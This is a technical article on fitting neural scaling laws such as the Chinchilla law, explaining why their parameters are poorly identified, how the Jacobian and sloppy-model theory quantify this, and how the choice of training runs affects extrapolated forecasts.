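# Identifiability and extrapolation of fitted neural scaling laws

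## The formula, the training runs and the forecast

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to the network's size and the amount of its training data. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a much larger run or to decide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. The usual formula has five parameters and fits the training runs closely. But quite different parameter values can fit the same runs almost equally well and still give different predictions for runs that nobody has done. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability, which is whether the data determine the parameters.

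### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens is about 14%. A lower loss is better, but its minimum is above zero because text isn't perfectly predictable.

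Two numbers describe a run: N, the number of parameters (the values in the network that training adjusts), and D, the number of training tokens. Papers differ on which parameters N includes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts them.

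The compute of a run, C, is its number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it as follows. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. The total is 6N per token, and so

C = 6ND.

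Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 6ND approximation with a full count of training operations for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The ratio of the full count to 6ND was between 0.99 and 1.10. The approximation gets worse for models with very long contexts, because attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text.

The tokens-per-parameter ratio (TPP) is k = D/N. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, a ratio of about 1. Its successor, Chinchilla, used roughly the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20.

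### The Chinchilla law and its rivals

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that most of any additional compute should go into model size, with the best N growing as C^0.73. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size. The numbers in both papers belong to the data and training recipes of their time, but the formula in the second has lasted. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, still describe its form as arguably the most popular one for fitting scaling laws. It is the Chinchilla law:

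L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network that has only N parameters. The term B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. A and B are the scale coefficients, α and β the exponents. Theory for simpler settings suggests a value of 1/2 for each exponent. The fit gave smaller ones:

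E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28.

With these values, doubling N cuts the size term by 21% and doubling D cuts the data term by 18%. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.08 nats and the data term is 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. For Gopher, the terms are 0.05 and 0.25, and the predicted loss is 1.99. The floor accounts for more than four fifths of the loss in both cases, so the other four parameters determine only the rest, about a quarter of a nat. The two exponents differ by only 0.06, and this difference, |α − β|, is the exponent gap (ε).

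Three other laws appear in the literature on this problem:

- The Kaplan law is L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D. It has no loss floor, and it puts size and data inside a common power, so that their effects interact.
- Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, added a floor to Kaplan's form in order to fit models of recorded speech: L = [L∞^(1/α) + (N_C/N)^(α_N/α) + (D_C/D)^(α_D/α)]^α.
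- Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the Chinchilla form for training that repeats its data, but replaced N and D with effective values: L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β.

In the repeated-data law, the effective data for U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass is D′ = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−R/r)), where r is a fitted constant. Muennighoff and colleagues found r to be about 15. With that value, four passes over a text count as about 3.7 times its length in fresh text, and no number of passes counts as more than 16 times. They treated excess parameters the same way. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) analyse all four laws side by side in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

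### The compute-optimal size

The most consequential use of the Chinchilla law is to choose N and D for a given budget. Once C is fixed, D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β.

A larger N shrinks the size term and enlarges the data term, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·(6/C)^β·N^β,

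and solving for N gives the compute-optimal size

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The matching amount of data is D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)). The loss floor does not appear in this formula. The scale coefficients affect only the constant G, while the exponents determine how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget. An error in G therefore changes every recommendation by the same factor, while the effect of an error in the exponents grows with the budget.

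The rounded exponents above give N* ∝ C^0.45, and Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46. If the compute budget grows 100-fold, the optimal model grows 8-fold with an exponent of 0.45, 10-fold with 0.50 and 29-fold with Kaplan's 0.73. A fixed ratio of D* to N* is optimal only if α = β, because the optimal ratio grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Here α exceeds β by 0.06, so the ratio roughly doubles for every thousandfold increase in compute.

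Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the same exponent in two other ways. They took the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to each resulting curve, which gave 0.49. They describe the three estimates as comparable, which is true for small models but not for large ones. A model with 400 million parameters should be trained on 7.7 billion tokens according to the parabolas and 9.2 billion according to the fitted law. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. The range reported for the fitted law's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is also implausibly narrow, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not recover the published fit in their replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

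### How researchers fit the law

The standard procedure also comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who call it Approach 3. For each run, it subtracts the logarithm of the observed loss from the logarithm of the predicted loss. The resulting residual measures relative error, so a residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1%.

One then applies the Huber loss to each residual z and sums the results. The Huber loss equals z²/2 when |z| is below a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond it. Because it grows only linearly for large residuals, a few outlying runs affect the fit less than they would under squared error. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so the linear part applies to any run that the formula misses by more than about 0.1%. They found that larger thresholds made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict the larger held-out runs badly.

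The total has many local minima, and an optimizer that only moves downhill can end in a poor one, so Hoffmann and colleagues started from many points. They worked with the logarithms of the coefficients, taking log A and log B from 0 to 25 in steps of 5, log E from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and each exponent from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. This grid has 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 starting points. From each one they ran L-BFGS, an algorithm that follows the gradient downhill and estimates the curvature from its recent steps. They kept the result with the lowest total.

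The output is a single set of five numbers. The procedure does not guarantee that this set is the true minimum, and Mlodozeniec and Frei show that it can be much worse. The output also omits the other parameter settings that fit almost as well.

Researchers vary this template. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same objective, tries thresholds from 10^−2 to 10^−6 and keeps the one with the best R², the share of variance explained. It also drops the runs with the least data, which had made the fit unstable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares the standard method with a least-squares routine from the SciPy library, using Hoffmann's starting grid for both. In units of 10^−5, the average errors were nearly equal on the training runs, at 0.8 and 0.9, and were 9.0 and 10.6 on held-out runs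 at fixed compute budgets.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and recorded how much of the procedure each disclosed. Forty-five give a quantified law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve and only 19 provide analysis code. Among papers that state the number of data points behind a fit, it ranges from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Thirteen papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The optimizers used to fit the curves include L-BFGS, plain least squares, Adam and exhaustive grid search.

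To see how much such choices matter, Li and colleagues refitted the law many times on three collections of runs: 245 data points that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, a set from Porian and colleagues, and their own runs of models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The choice of starting points changed the fitted law. On the reconstructed data, a search that began at Hoffmann's published coefficients ended almost exactly there, although searching from the full grid of starting points found a fit with lower error. On their own runs, the full grid often produced the law furthest from Hoffmann's. Leaving embeddings out of N changed the law substantially on the Porian data, and the difference grew with scale. Changing the error measure mattered less than most of the other choices, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

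One of these refits varied the choice of runs rather than the method. Li and colleagues fitted the law once to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and once to runs with at least 22, so both sets excluded the customary ratio of 20. For budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, the first fit gave an optimal ratio below 18 and the second gave one above 22. This difference is hard to attribute to the optimizer, so it is worth examining where the runs lie in the plane of N and D.

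### Where the runs lie, and where the forecast lies

Each training run is a point on a chart with N on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales. Researchers arrange these points in four main ways.

In the simplest layout, all runs share one ratio of tokens to parameters, so they lie on a single ray, D = kN, which is a straight line rising at 45 degrees on this chart. According to Kricheli and colleagues, the DataDecide project fitted eight variants of scaling law using only runs at 100 tokens per parameter. Repeating the layout at several ratios produces a fan of rays, which appear on the chart as parallel lines. Kricheli and colleagues trained a fan of twelve ratios between 1 and 5 for their own experiments, so their runs cover a strip of the chart only a factor of five wide.

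A grid pairs every model size with every dataset size, so N and D vary independently. Kricheli and colleagues crossed ten model sizes with twelve datasets of about 10 million to 276 million tokens. IsoFLOP slices, the layout behind Hoffmann's parabolas, hold compute fixed. Since C = 6ND, each slice on log-log axes is a line that falls at 45 degrees and cuts across the rays. The ratio of tokens to parameters along a slice is k = C/(6N²), so halving the model size quadruples it.

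A design is collinear if its runs lie on one ray or a few rays, and non-collinear if they form a grid or a set of isoFLOP slices. The difference is one of degree, since a fan of rays with ratios from 1 to 1,000 would cover much of the chart. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, pooled from their first two approaches, span ratios from 0.04 to 341.

The difficulty of a prediction depends on where it falls relative to these points. Suppose all the runs have 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The loss of a 500-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens then lies within the data, and almost any formula that fits well will predict it accurately. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens lies further along the trained ray. Predicting its loss requires the trend to continue, but not knowledge of how size and data contribute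 separately. A model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens has a ratio of 200, so predicting its loss is an off-ray prediction. This does require knowing the separate contributions, because only D differs from the largest run.

Kricheli and colleagues built their tests around a similar distinction, holding back one set of runs just beyond the end of their fan and another set off it. Choosing a compute-optimal size is also an off-ray prediction, even when the chosen model lies on the trained ray, because it requires comparing that model's loss with the losses of models at other ratios.

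### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if noiseless data from the chosen runs would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the noisy data available determine it precisely enough to be useful.

Identifiability fails structurally, for example, when all runs lie on one ray, D = kN, and the two exponents are equal. The Chinchilla law then becomes L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α), so the losses depend on A and B only through the sum ψ = A + B·k^(−α). With k = 20 and α = 0.3, raising B by 100 and lowering A by 40.7 leaves every loss on the ray unchanged. More runs on the ray, or more precise ones, would therefore not separate A from B.

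Identifiability can also fail in practice, as it does on the ray at k = 20 with Hoffmann's exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. Perfect data would separate the two powers of N, provided one knew which belonged to model size. But raising B by 10% and lowering A by 14% changes the predicted loss along the ray by at most 0.007 nats, or 0.2%, between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and small adjustments to the other three parameters can offset part of that. Kricheli and colleagues call such coefficients "practically unidentifiable". At 1 billion parameters, the same change to A and B moves the predicted loss by 0.004 nats on the ray, but by 0.022 nats if the model is trained on 200 billion tokens.

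## How the Jacobian shows which parameters the data can fix

When every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, raising B by 10% and lowering A by 14% nearly cancel in the predicted loss. The Jacobian gives a systematic way to find such trade-offs. It is a table of how much each predicted loss changes when each fitted parameter changes slightly. From it, we can calculate which combinations of fitted parameters the runs determine well and which they determine poorly.

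### From residuals to standard errors

Suppose we fit p parameters, which form a vector θ, to m training runs. For the Chinchilla law, p = 5 and θ = (E, A, B, α, β). Let L_i be the observed loss of run i and f_i(θ) the loss the formula predicts. The residual is r_i = L_i − f_i(θ), and least squares minimizes ½Σr_i² over θ.

The Jacobian J has one row for each run and one column for each parameter, with entries

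J_ij = ∂f_i/∂θ_j.

The column for the loss floor E, for example, consists entirely of ones, because raising E by 0.01 raises every predicted loss by 0.01.

If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the predicted losses move by approximately JΔ, and the residuals become r − JΔ. This approximation turns the problem into an ordinary linear regression in which the columns of J are the explanatory variables. Setting the derivative of ½‖r − JΔ‖² to zero gives the normal equations

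(JᵀJ)Δ = Jᵀr.

The Gauss–Newton method solves these equations for Δ, moves the parameters by that amount, recomputes J and repeats until the steps become negligible.

The matrix JᵀJ has one row and one column per parameter. Each diagonal entry is the sum of squares of one parameter's column in J, which measures how strongly the predictions for the runs respond to that parameter. An off-diagonal entry is large when two parameters affect the predictions for the same runs in similar proportions.

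The same matrix gives the uncertainty of the fit. Suppose that the formula is correct, with true parameters θ*, and that each observed loss contains independent noise of variance σ². At θ* the residuals are just the noise, ξ, so the normal equations give the error of the estimate as

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀξ.

Since the covariance of ξ is σ² times the identity matrix, the covariance of the estimate is (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(σ²I)J(JᵀJ)⁻¹, which simplifies to

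Cov(θ̂) ≈ σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹.

The standard errors of the parameters are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. With a single parameter, the standard error is σ/√(ΣJ_i²), and four times as many runs of the same kind halve it. With several parameters, the inverse also depends on the dot products between the columns of J.

The noise enters this formula only through σ². The matrix JᵀJ depends on the N and D of each run and on the parameter values used to evaluate the derivatives. A researcher with rough parameter values from the literature can therefore compute JᵀJ before training anything.

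Scaling-law fits usually minimize the Huber loss of logarithmic residuals. This loss changes only the weights of the Jacobian's rows, so the matrix becomes JᵀWJ, where W is a diagonal matrix of weights. Kricheli and colleagues prove that a badly conditioned fit stays badly conditioned under this reweighting, as long as the objective is smooth and the weights stay between fixed positive bounds. Two proportional columns remain proportional after their rows are reweighted.

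### Well-determined and sloppy directions

Because JᵀJ is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v_k, each with an eigenvalue λ_k that is zero or positive. An eigenvector here is a recipe for changing several parameters at once. If the parameters move a distance t along v_k, the squared changes in the predicted losses add up to

‖J·t·v_k‖² = t²λ_k.

The standard error of the combination v_k·θ is σ/√λ_k, so the runs determine a combination well when its eigenvalue λ_k is large. Such combinations are called stiff. Directions with small eigenvalues are called sloppy, because the parameters can change a lot along them while the predicted losses barely change.

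In the linear approximation, the parameter settings that fit almost as well as the best one fill an ellipsoid around it. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors, and the length of the axis along the kth eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ_k. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, so the longest axis is √κ times as long as the shortest, or a thousand times as long when κ is one million.

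The variance of a single parameter collects a contribution from every direction:

Var(θ̂_j) ≈ σ²·Σ_k (v_kj)²/λ_k,

where v_kj is the part that parameter j plays in eigenvector k. One very small eigenvalue is enough to make every parameter with a substantial part in its eigenvector uncertain.

### Two columns with a correlation of 0.99

Consider a formula with two coefficients, a and b. Scale the two columns of J to unit length, and let the correlation between them be 0.99. (Correlation here means the cosine of the angle between the columns, without subtracting their averages.) Then

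JᵀJ = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1].

Its eigenvalues are 1.99 along (1, 1), where a and b rise together, and 0.01 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, so κ = 199.

Inverting the matrix gives each coefficient a variance of σ²/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50σ². The standard error of each is therefore 7.1σ, compared with σ if the columns were uncorrelated. Regression textbooks call the factor of 50 the variance inflation factor. The errors in a and b have a correlation of −0.99, so they mostly cancel in the sum. The standard error of a + b is 1.0σ, while that of a − b is 14σ.

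| Correlation of the columns | κ | Standard error of a or b | Standard error of a + b | Standard error of a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0σ | 1.4σ | 1.4σ |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.3σ | 1.0σ | 4.5σ |
| 0.99 | 199 | 7.1σ | 1.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 22.4σ | 1.0σ | 44.7σ |

If both coefficients are truly 1 and σ is 0.05, the 95% interval for each runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, but the interval for their sum runs from 1.9 to 2.1. The quality of the fit alone would not reveal how uncertain the individual coefficients are.

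Fifty times as many runs of the same kind would bring the standard error of each coefficient back down to σ, but κ would still be 199. Keeping the original number of runs but choosing them so that the columns have a correlation of 0.9 would cut the standard error to 2.3σ.

### Sloppy models

The word "sloppy" comes from James Sethna's group at Cornell, which encountered the problem in models of living cells. These models consist of differential equations for the concentrations of many molecules, with dozens of unknown reaction rates. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) collected 17 published models of processes such as circadian rhythm, metabolism and cell division, with from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they simulated complete data from the published parameter values and computed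 the equivalent of JᵀJ.

Every model had eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten, and in all but one the spread exceeded a factor of a million. The eigenvalues were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no gap separated the parameter combinations that mattered from those that did not. The eigenvectors rarely lined up with single parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues also calculated how precisely a very generous dataset would fix each parameter, assuming 100 data points per parameter and a 10% error on each point. For most of the models, many parameters still had 95% intervals that spanned more than a factor of two.

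In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) report similar spectra in models of atomic forces, insect flight and particle accelerators. They trace the pattern to measurements of collective behaviour. If the data reflect only the total effect of many parameters, a change in one can offset a change in another. The Chinchilla law has only five parameters, far fewer than most of these models, so this compensation matters more for it than a regular spacing of eigenvalues.

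Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, gave the theory a geometric form. A complete set of predictions is a single point in a space with one axis for each measurement. As the parameters range over all their possible values, this point traces out a surface called the model manifold. Fitting by least squares means finding the point on the surface closest to the data. For the formula e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), measured at three times, the manifold is a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. The sheet has edges because the predictions stay finite even when a decay rate goes to zero or infinity.

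With more parameters, the manifold resembles a ribbon that is long in one direction, narrower in the next and very thin in others. In an eight-dimensional example, the widths ranged over a factor of about 10,000. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna explain this by treating a fit as a kind of interpolation. If the predictions vary smoothly with time, on a typical timescale R, then fixing the output at several times within that span leaves the rest of the curve little room to vary, because a polynomial through those points approximates it closely. Each additional fixed point shrinks the remaining variation by a roughly constant factor, about the distance to the new point divided by R, so the widths form roughly a geometric series.

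A sum of decaying exponentials with positive amplitudes illustrates the effect. If the sum is 1 at time 0 and 1/e at time 1, it can be anywhere between 0.37 and 0.61 at time ½. Fixing that third value as well sharply narrows the range of possible values at all other times. A later review, *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), presents rigorous bounds of this kind for nonlinear least squares, based on the smoothness of the predictions.

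A thin direction of the manifold corresponds to a sloppy direction in the parameters, since a large change in the parameters produces only a small change in the predictions. This makes fitting harder, because optimizers can drift towards extreme parameter values and get stuck. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna tested several optimizers on a problem harder than a typical scaling-law fit, a sum of four exponentials with starting points chosen near an edge of the manifold. BFGS, whose memory-saving version L-BFGS is used for scaling laws, found the best fit in 8% of attempts. A traditional version of Levenberg–Marquardt, an algorithm made for least squares, found it in 33%, and the researchers' improved version found it in 65%.

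### Power laws as exponentials

The exponential examples bear directly on scaling laws, because a power law in N is an exponential in the logarithm of N:

A/N^α = A·e^(−αx), with x = ln N.

Here x takes the place of time, and the exponent α becomes a decay rate. On a ray D = kN, the Chinchilla law turns into

L = E + A·e^(−αx) + B·k^(−β)·e^(−βx),

which is a sum of two decaying exponentials on a constant background. With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 and 0.28, the first term halves every 2.0 units of x and the second every 2.5. Runs from 70 million to 16 billion parameters cover 5.4 units. Separating the two terms is therefore like separating two radioactive isotopes with half-lives of 2.0 and 2.5 hours from 5.4 hours of readings, using a counter whose background rate is also unknown.

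Numerical analysts have known about this difficulty since at least 1956, when Cornelius Lanczos discussed it in his textbook *Applied Analysis*. His well-known example involves the function

0.0951·e^(−x) + 0.8607·e^(−3x) + 1.5576·e^(−5x).

Between x = 0 and x = 1.15, it never differs by more than 0.007 from

0.305·e^(−1.58x) + 2.202·e^(−4.45x),

even though the values start at 2.5. The two formulas have different numbers of terms and no decay rate in common. With data accurate to two decimal places, it would be very hard to tell which of them had produced the readings.

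In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) apply this older work to scaling laws that add several power-law terms. When the exponents are close and the small runs cover a narrow range on a logarithmic scale, the terms become nearly collinear, and noise in the measured losses causes large extrapolation errors. Runs that vary D at a fixed N avoid part of this problem, because the size term stays constant while the data term changes.

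### Units, logarithms and the condition number

A condition number depends on how one writes the parameters. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, replacing b with c = 1,000b shrinks the second column of J by a factor of 1,000 and raises κ from 199 to about 50 million, but the predictions and the standard error of b do not change. Using a + b and a suitably scaled a − b as the parameters instead lowers κ to 1 without making a or b any less uncertain. More generally, Transtrum and colleagues note in their 2015 review that a linear change of parameters can turn JᵀJ into any positive definite matrix without changing any prediction.

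The choice of parameterization matters for the Chinchilla law because its parameters differ so much in size. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted log A instead of A, which multiplies the corresponding column of J by A, about 406, and the diagonal entry of JᵀJ by A², about 165,000. A value of κ for a scaling law is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parameters it refers to.

This is a serious objection to reading too much into a large κ, but the choice of units does not fully explain sloppiness. Gutenkunst and colleagues differentiated with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so each derivative describes the effect of a proportional change. They also recomputed the spectrum of one model after setting all its concentrations and rate constants to one, and the eigenvalues still spanned five powers of ten. The widths of the model manifold are a better answer in principle, because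 distances between predictions do not depend on how the model is parameterized. In the eight-dimensional example of Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, the square roots of the eigenvalues closely followed these widths.

A simpler remedy is to scale every column of J to unit length, which makes κ depend only on the correlations between columns. Kricheli and colleagues do this for the scale coefficients of the Kaplan law and find a κ of 160 to 170 on one ray. That is close to the value in the two-column example, so the columns must overlap about as much. But scaling discards the lengths of the columns, which measure how much total information the runs contain about each parameter.

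Reporting the standard error of a quantity that someone will use, such as an exponent or a predicted loss, is usually more informative. In the linear approximation, this standard error does not depend on the units chosen for the parameters. Taking logarithms does matter when the uncertainty is large, because a symmetric interval for log A becomes asymmetric for A, and a symmetric interval for A may include negative values. The linear approximation is then doubtful, and it is safer to use a profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits the others each time.

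### Good predictions from loose parameters

A loosely determined parameter does not always spoil a prediction. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the new prediction with respect to each parameter, in effect one more row of the Jacobian. The variance of the prediction is then

σ²·gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g = σ²·Σ_k (g·v_k)²/λ_k.

A small eigenvalue makes a prediction more uncertain only if g has a component along its eigenvector. In the two-column example, a prediction equal to a + b has a standard error of 1.0σ. For a + b/2, the standard error is 3.6σ because halving the weight on b stops the errors in a and b from cancelling.

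The best-known demonstration comes from a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Kevin Brown and co-workers had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95% interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions. Experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered measuring the parameters directly instead of fitting them. One of the predictions depended on 24 parameters, and a researcher would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to match the precision of the original fit. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. The direct measurements would determine each parameter more precisely than the fit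 had, but their errors would no longer compensate for one another.

Uncertain parameters can still harm a scaling law's forecasts, so one has to check each forecast separately. According to Transtrum and colleagues, a sloppy model predicts well only if the new prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the data or interpolates among the observations. A forecast for a model ten times larger than any in the data does not interpolate. A forecast at another ratio of tokens to parameters changes the relative weights of the two power-law terms, much as going from a + b to a + b/2 does in the example.

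Gutenkunst and colleagues also used a different method from the standard scaling-law procedure, which returns a single parameter set. They calculated their uncertainties from many parameter sets that were consistent with the data, and they considered a prediction from the single best set to be of little value. A single set does not show whether a forecast lies along a stiff or a sloppy direction.

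### Sloppiness and practical identifiability

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, disagreed with some researchers who took the work on sloppy models to mean that estimating their parameters was hopeless. In a longer paper with Alejandro Villaverde, *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability* (2016), they call a model sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue is less than a thousandth of its largest. They point out that this ratio describes the shape of the ellipsoid of good fits, whereas practical identifiability depends on its size, and ellipsoids of the same shape can differ in size.

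Standard errors from the covariance formula are proportional to the noise level σ, but the condition number κ does not depend on it. In the two-column example, κ is 199 at any noise level. If the coefficients are near 1 and σ is 0.001, each has a standard error of 0.007, which is good enough for most uses. If σ is 0.1, the standard error is 0.7 and the individual values are nearly useless.

Chis and colleagues support their argument with a simulated chain of chemical reactions that has 16 parameters. After one initial experiment and two designed to be as informative as possible, the smallest eigenvalue was still only about 1/5,000 of the largest, so the model remained sloppy by their definition. But the confidence intervals averaged about ±5% of the parameter values, and the widest was about ±11%. They also describe a two-parameter model that is not sloppy but whose parameters the data do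 not determine.

Another example from Chis and colleagues is less convincing. In a model of ethanol fermentation, they varied one poorly determined parameter from half to twice its best value while holding the others fixed. The predicted amounts of cells and sugar hardly changed, but the predicted ethanol changed clearly towards the end. They take this as evidence that a sloppy parameter can matter for predictions. However, a sloppy direction is a combination of parameter changes, and changing one parameter alone generally doesn't follow it. They acknowledge that a second, highly correlated parameter could compensate for the change. The example does show that one cannot safely set such a parameter to any value and leave the rest unchanged.

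The two sides disagree more about how much data an experimenter can realistically collect than about the mathematics. Gutenkunst and colleagues had noted that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would remove it. In 2010 Joshua Apgar and co-workers argued that well-chosen experiments could do much of this in practice. Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and Sethna replied that the model remained sloppy even then and that the experiments required too much data. Chis and colleagues answer that the aim should be narrow confidence intervals rather than a small κ.

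They tested this on a simulated network of six genes, using different criteria to choose experiments within a fixed budget. Making the eigenvalues as equal as possible gave confidence intervals that averaged 23%, with the widest at 81%. Maximizing the smallest eigenvalue gave a ratio of largest to smallest that was about 24 times worse, but the intervals averaged 17% and the widest was 58%. This is expected from the covariance formula, because the smallest eigenvalue sets the variance in the worst direction, and reducing the largest doesn't improve it.

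If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, κ is infinite and the parameters are unidentifiable at any noise level. This happens with the Chinchilla law on one ray when the two exponents are equal. If the exponents differ slightly, a large κ means that A and B may be poorly determined, but whether their estimates are usable also depends on the noise level and the number of runs.

Where measurements are taken can matter more than how many there are. In the fermentation model, only the last ethanol readings carried information about the two most poorly determined parameters. Thirty readings at well-chosen times gave narrower intervals for both parameters than sixty evenly spaced ones. For a scaling law, the equivalent choice is which combinations of N and D to use in the training runs.

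## How the coefficient, the exponent and the loss floor trade off

Training at well-separated ratios of tokens to parameters removes the ambiguity between A and B that a single ray leaves. But even on a full grid, where N and D vary independently, the coefficient and exponent of each power-law term can still trade off against each other and against the loss floor, because a power law bends very little over the range of sizes that researchers can afford to train.

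### Level, slope and curvature

Take one row of a grid, in which models of different sizes all train on the same number of tokens. The data term is constant along the row and merges with the loss floor, so the Chinchilla law becomes

L = F + A·N^(−α), with F = E + B/D^β.

Let N₀ be the geometric mean of the model sizes, u = ln(N/N₀) the distance from it on a logarithmic scale, and a = A·N₀^(−α) the size term at N₀. Expanding in u gives

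L = F + a·e^(−αu) = (F + a) − aα·u + ½aα²·u² − …

Near the middle of the range, the curve therefore has a level F + a, a downward slope s = aα and a curvature c = aα². Solving for the parameters gives

α = c/s, a = s²/c, F = level − s²/c.

The estimates of the coefficient a, the exponent α and the loss floor F all depend on the curvature of the losses in ln N. If the losses lay on a straight line in ln N, any F below the level would match both the level and the slope s, with a set to the level minus F and α set to s/a.

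The curvature is small compared with the overall drop in the size term. With the values of Hoffmann and colleagues, this term falls by 0.42 nats, from 0.774 at 100 million parameters to 0.354 at 1 billion. At 316 million, the middle of this range on a log scale, the curve lies only 0.041 nats below the straight line through its ends, and the best straight line misses the curve by at most about 0.02 nats. Suppose ten models, evenly spaced on the log scale over this range, each have noise of 0.005 nats, about 0.2% of the total loss. The runs then determine the slope to about 1% but the curvature only to about 11%. The fitted exponent is 0.34 ± 0.04, and the loss floor F has a standard error of about 0.06 nats.

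A wider range of sizes helps more than extra runs. Spreading the same ten runs over a factor of 100 in size instead of 10 doubles the range on a log scale. The u² term grows with the square of that range, so the error in the curvature falls by roughly a factor of four. Achieving the same reduction within the original range would take 16 times as many runs.

A wrong floor therefore produces a wrong exponent. If F is too high, the loss minus F is too small at every model size, so the same absolute drop in loss is a larger proportional drop and requires a larger exponent. The table shows the values of A and α that keep the losses at 100 million and 1 billion parameters exactly the same when F is shifted by a chosen amount.

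| Change in floor (nats) | α | A | Change in loss at 316 million parameters (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.28 | 166 | +0.006 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 406 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 0.42 | 1,667 | −0.010 |
| +0.2 | 0.57 | 21,554 | −0.026 |

Raising the floor by 0.1 nats changes the fit by at most about 0.4% of the loss, and small adjustments to the level would halve that. The same change raises the predicted loss at 10 billion parameters by 0.034 nats.

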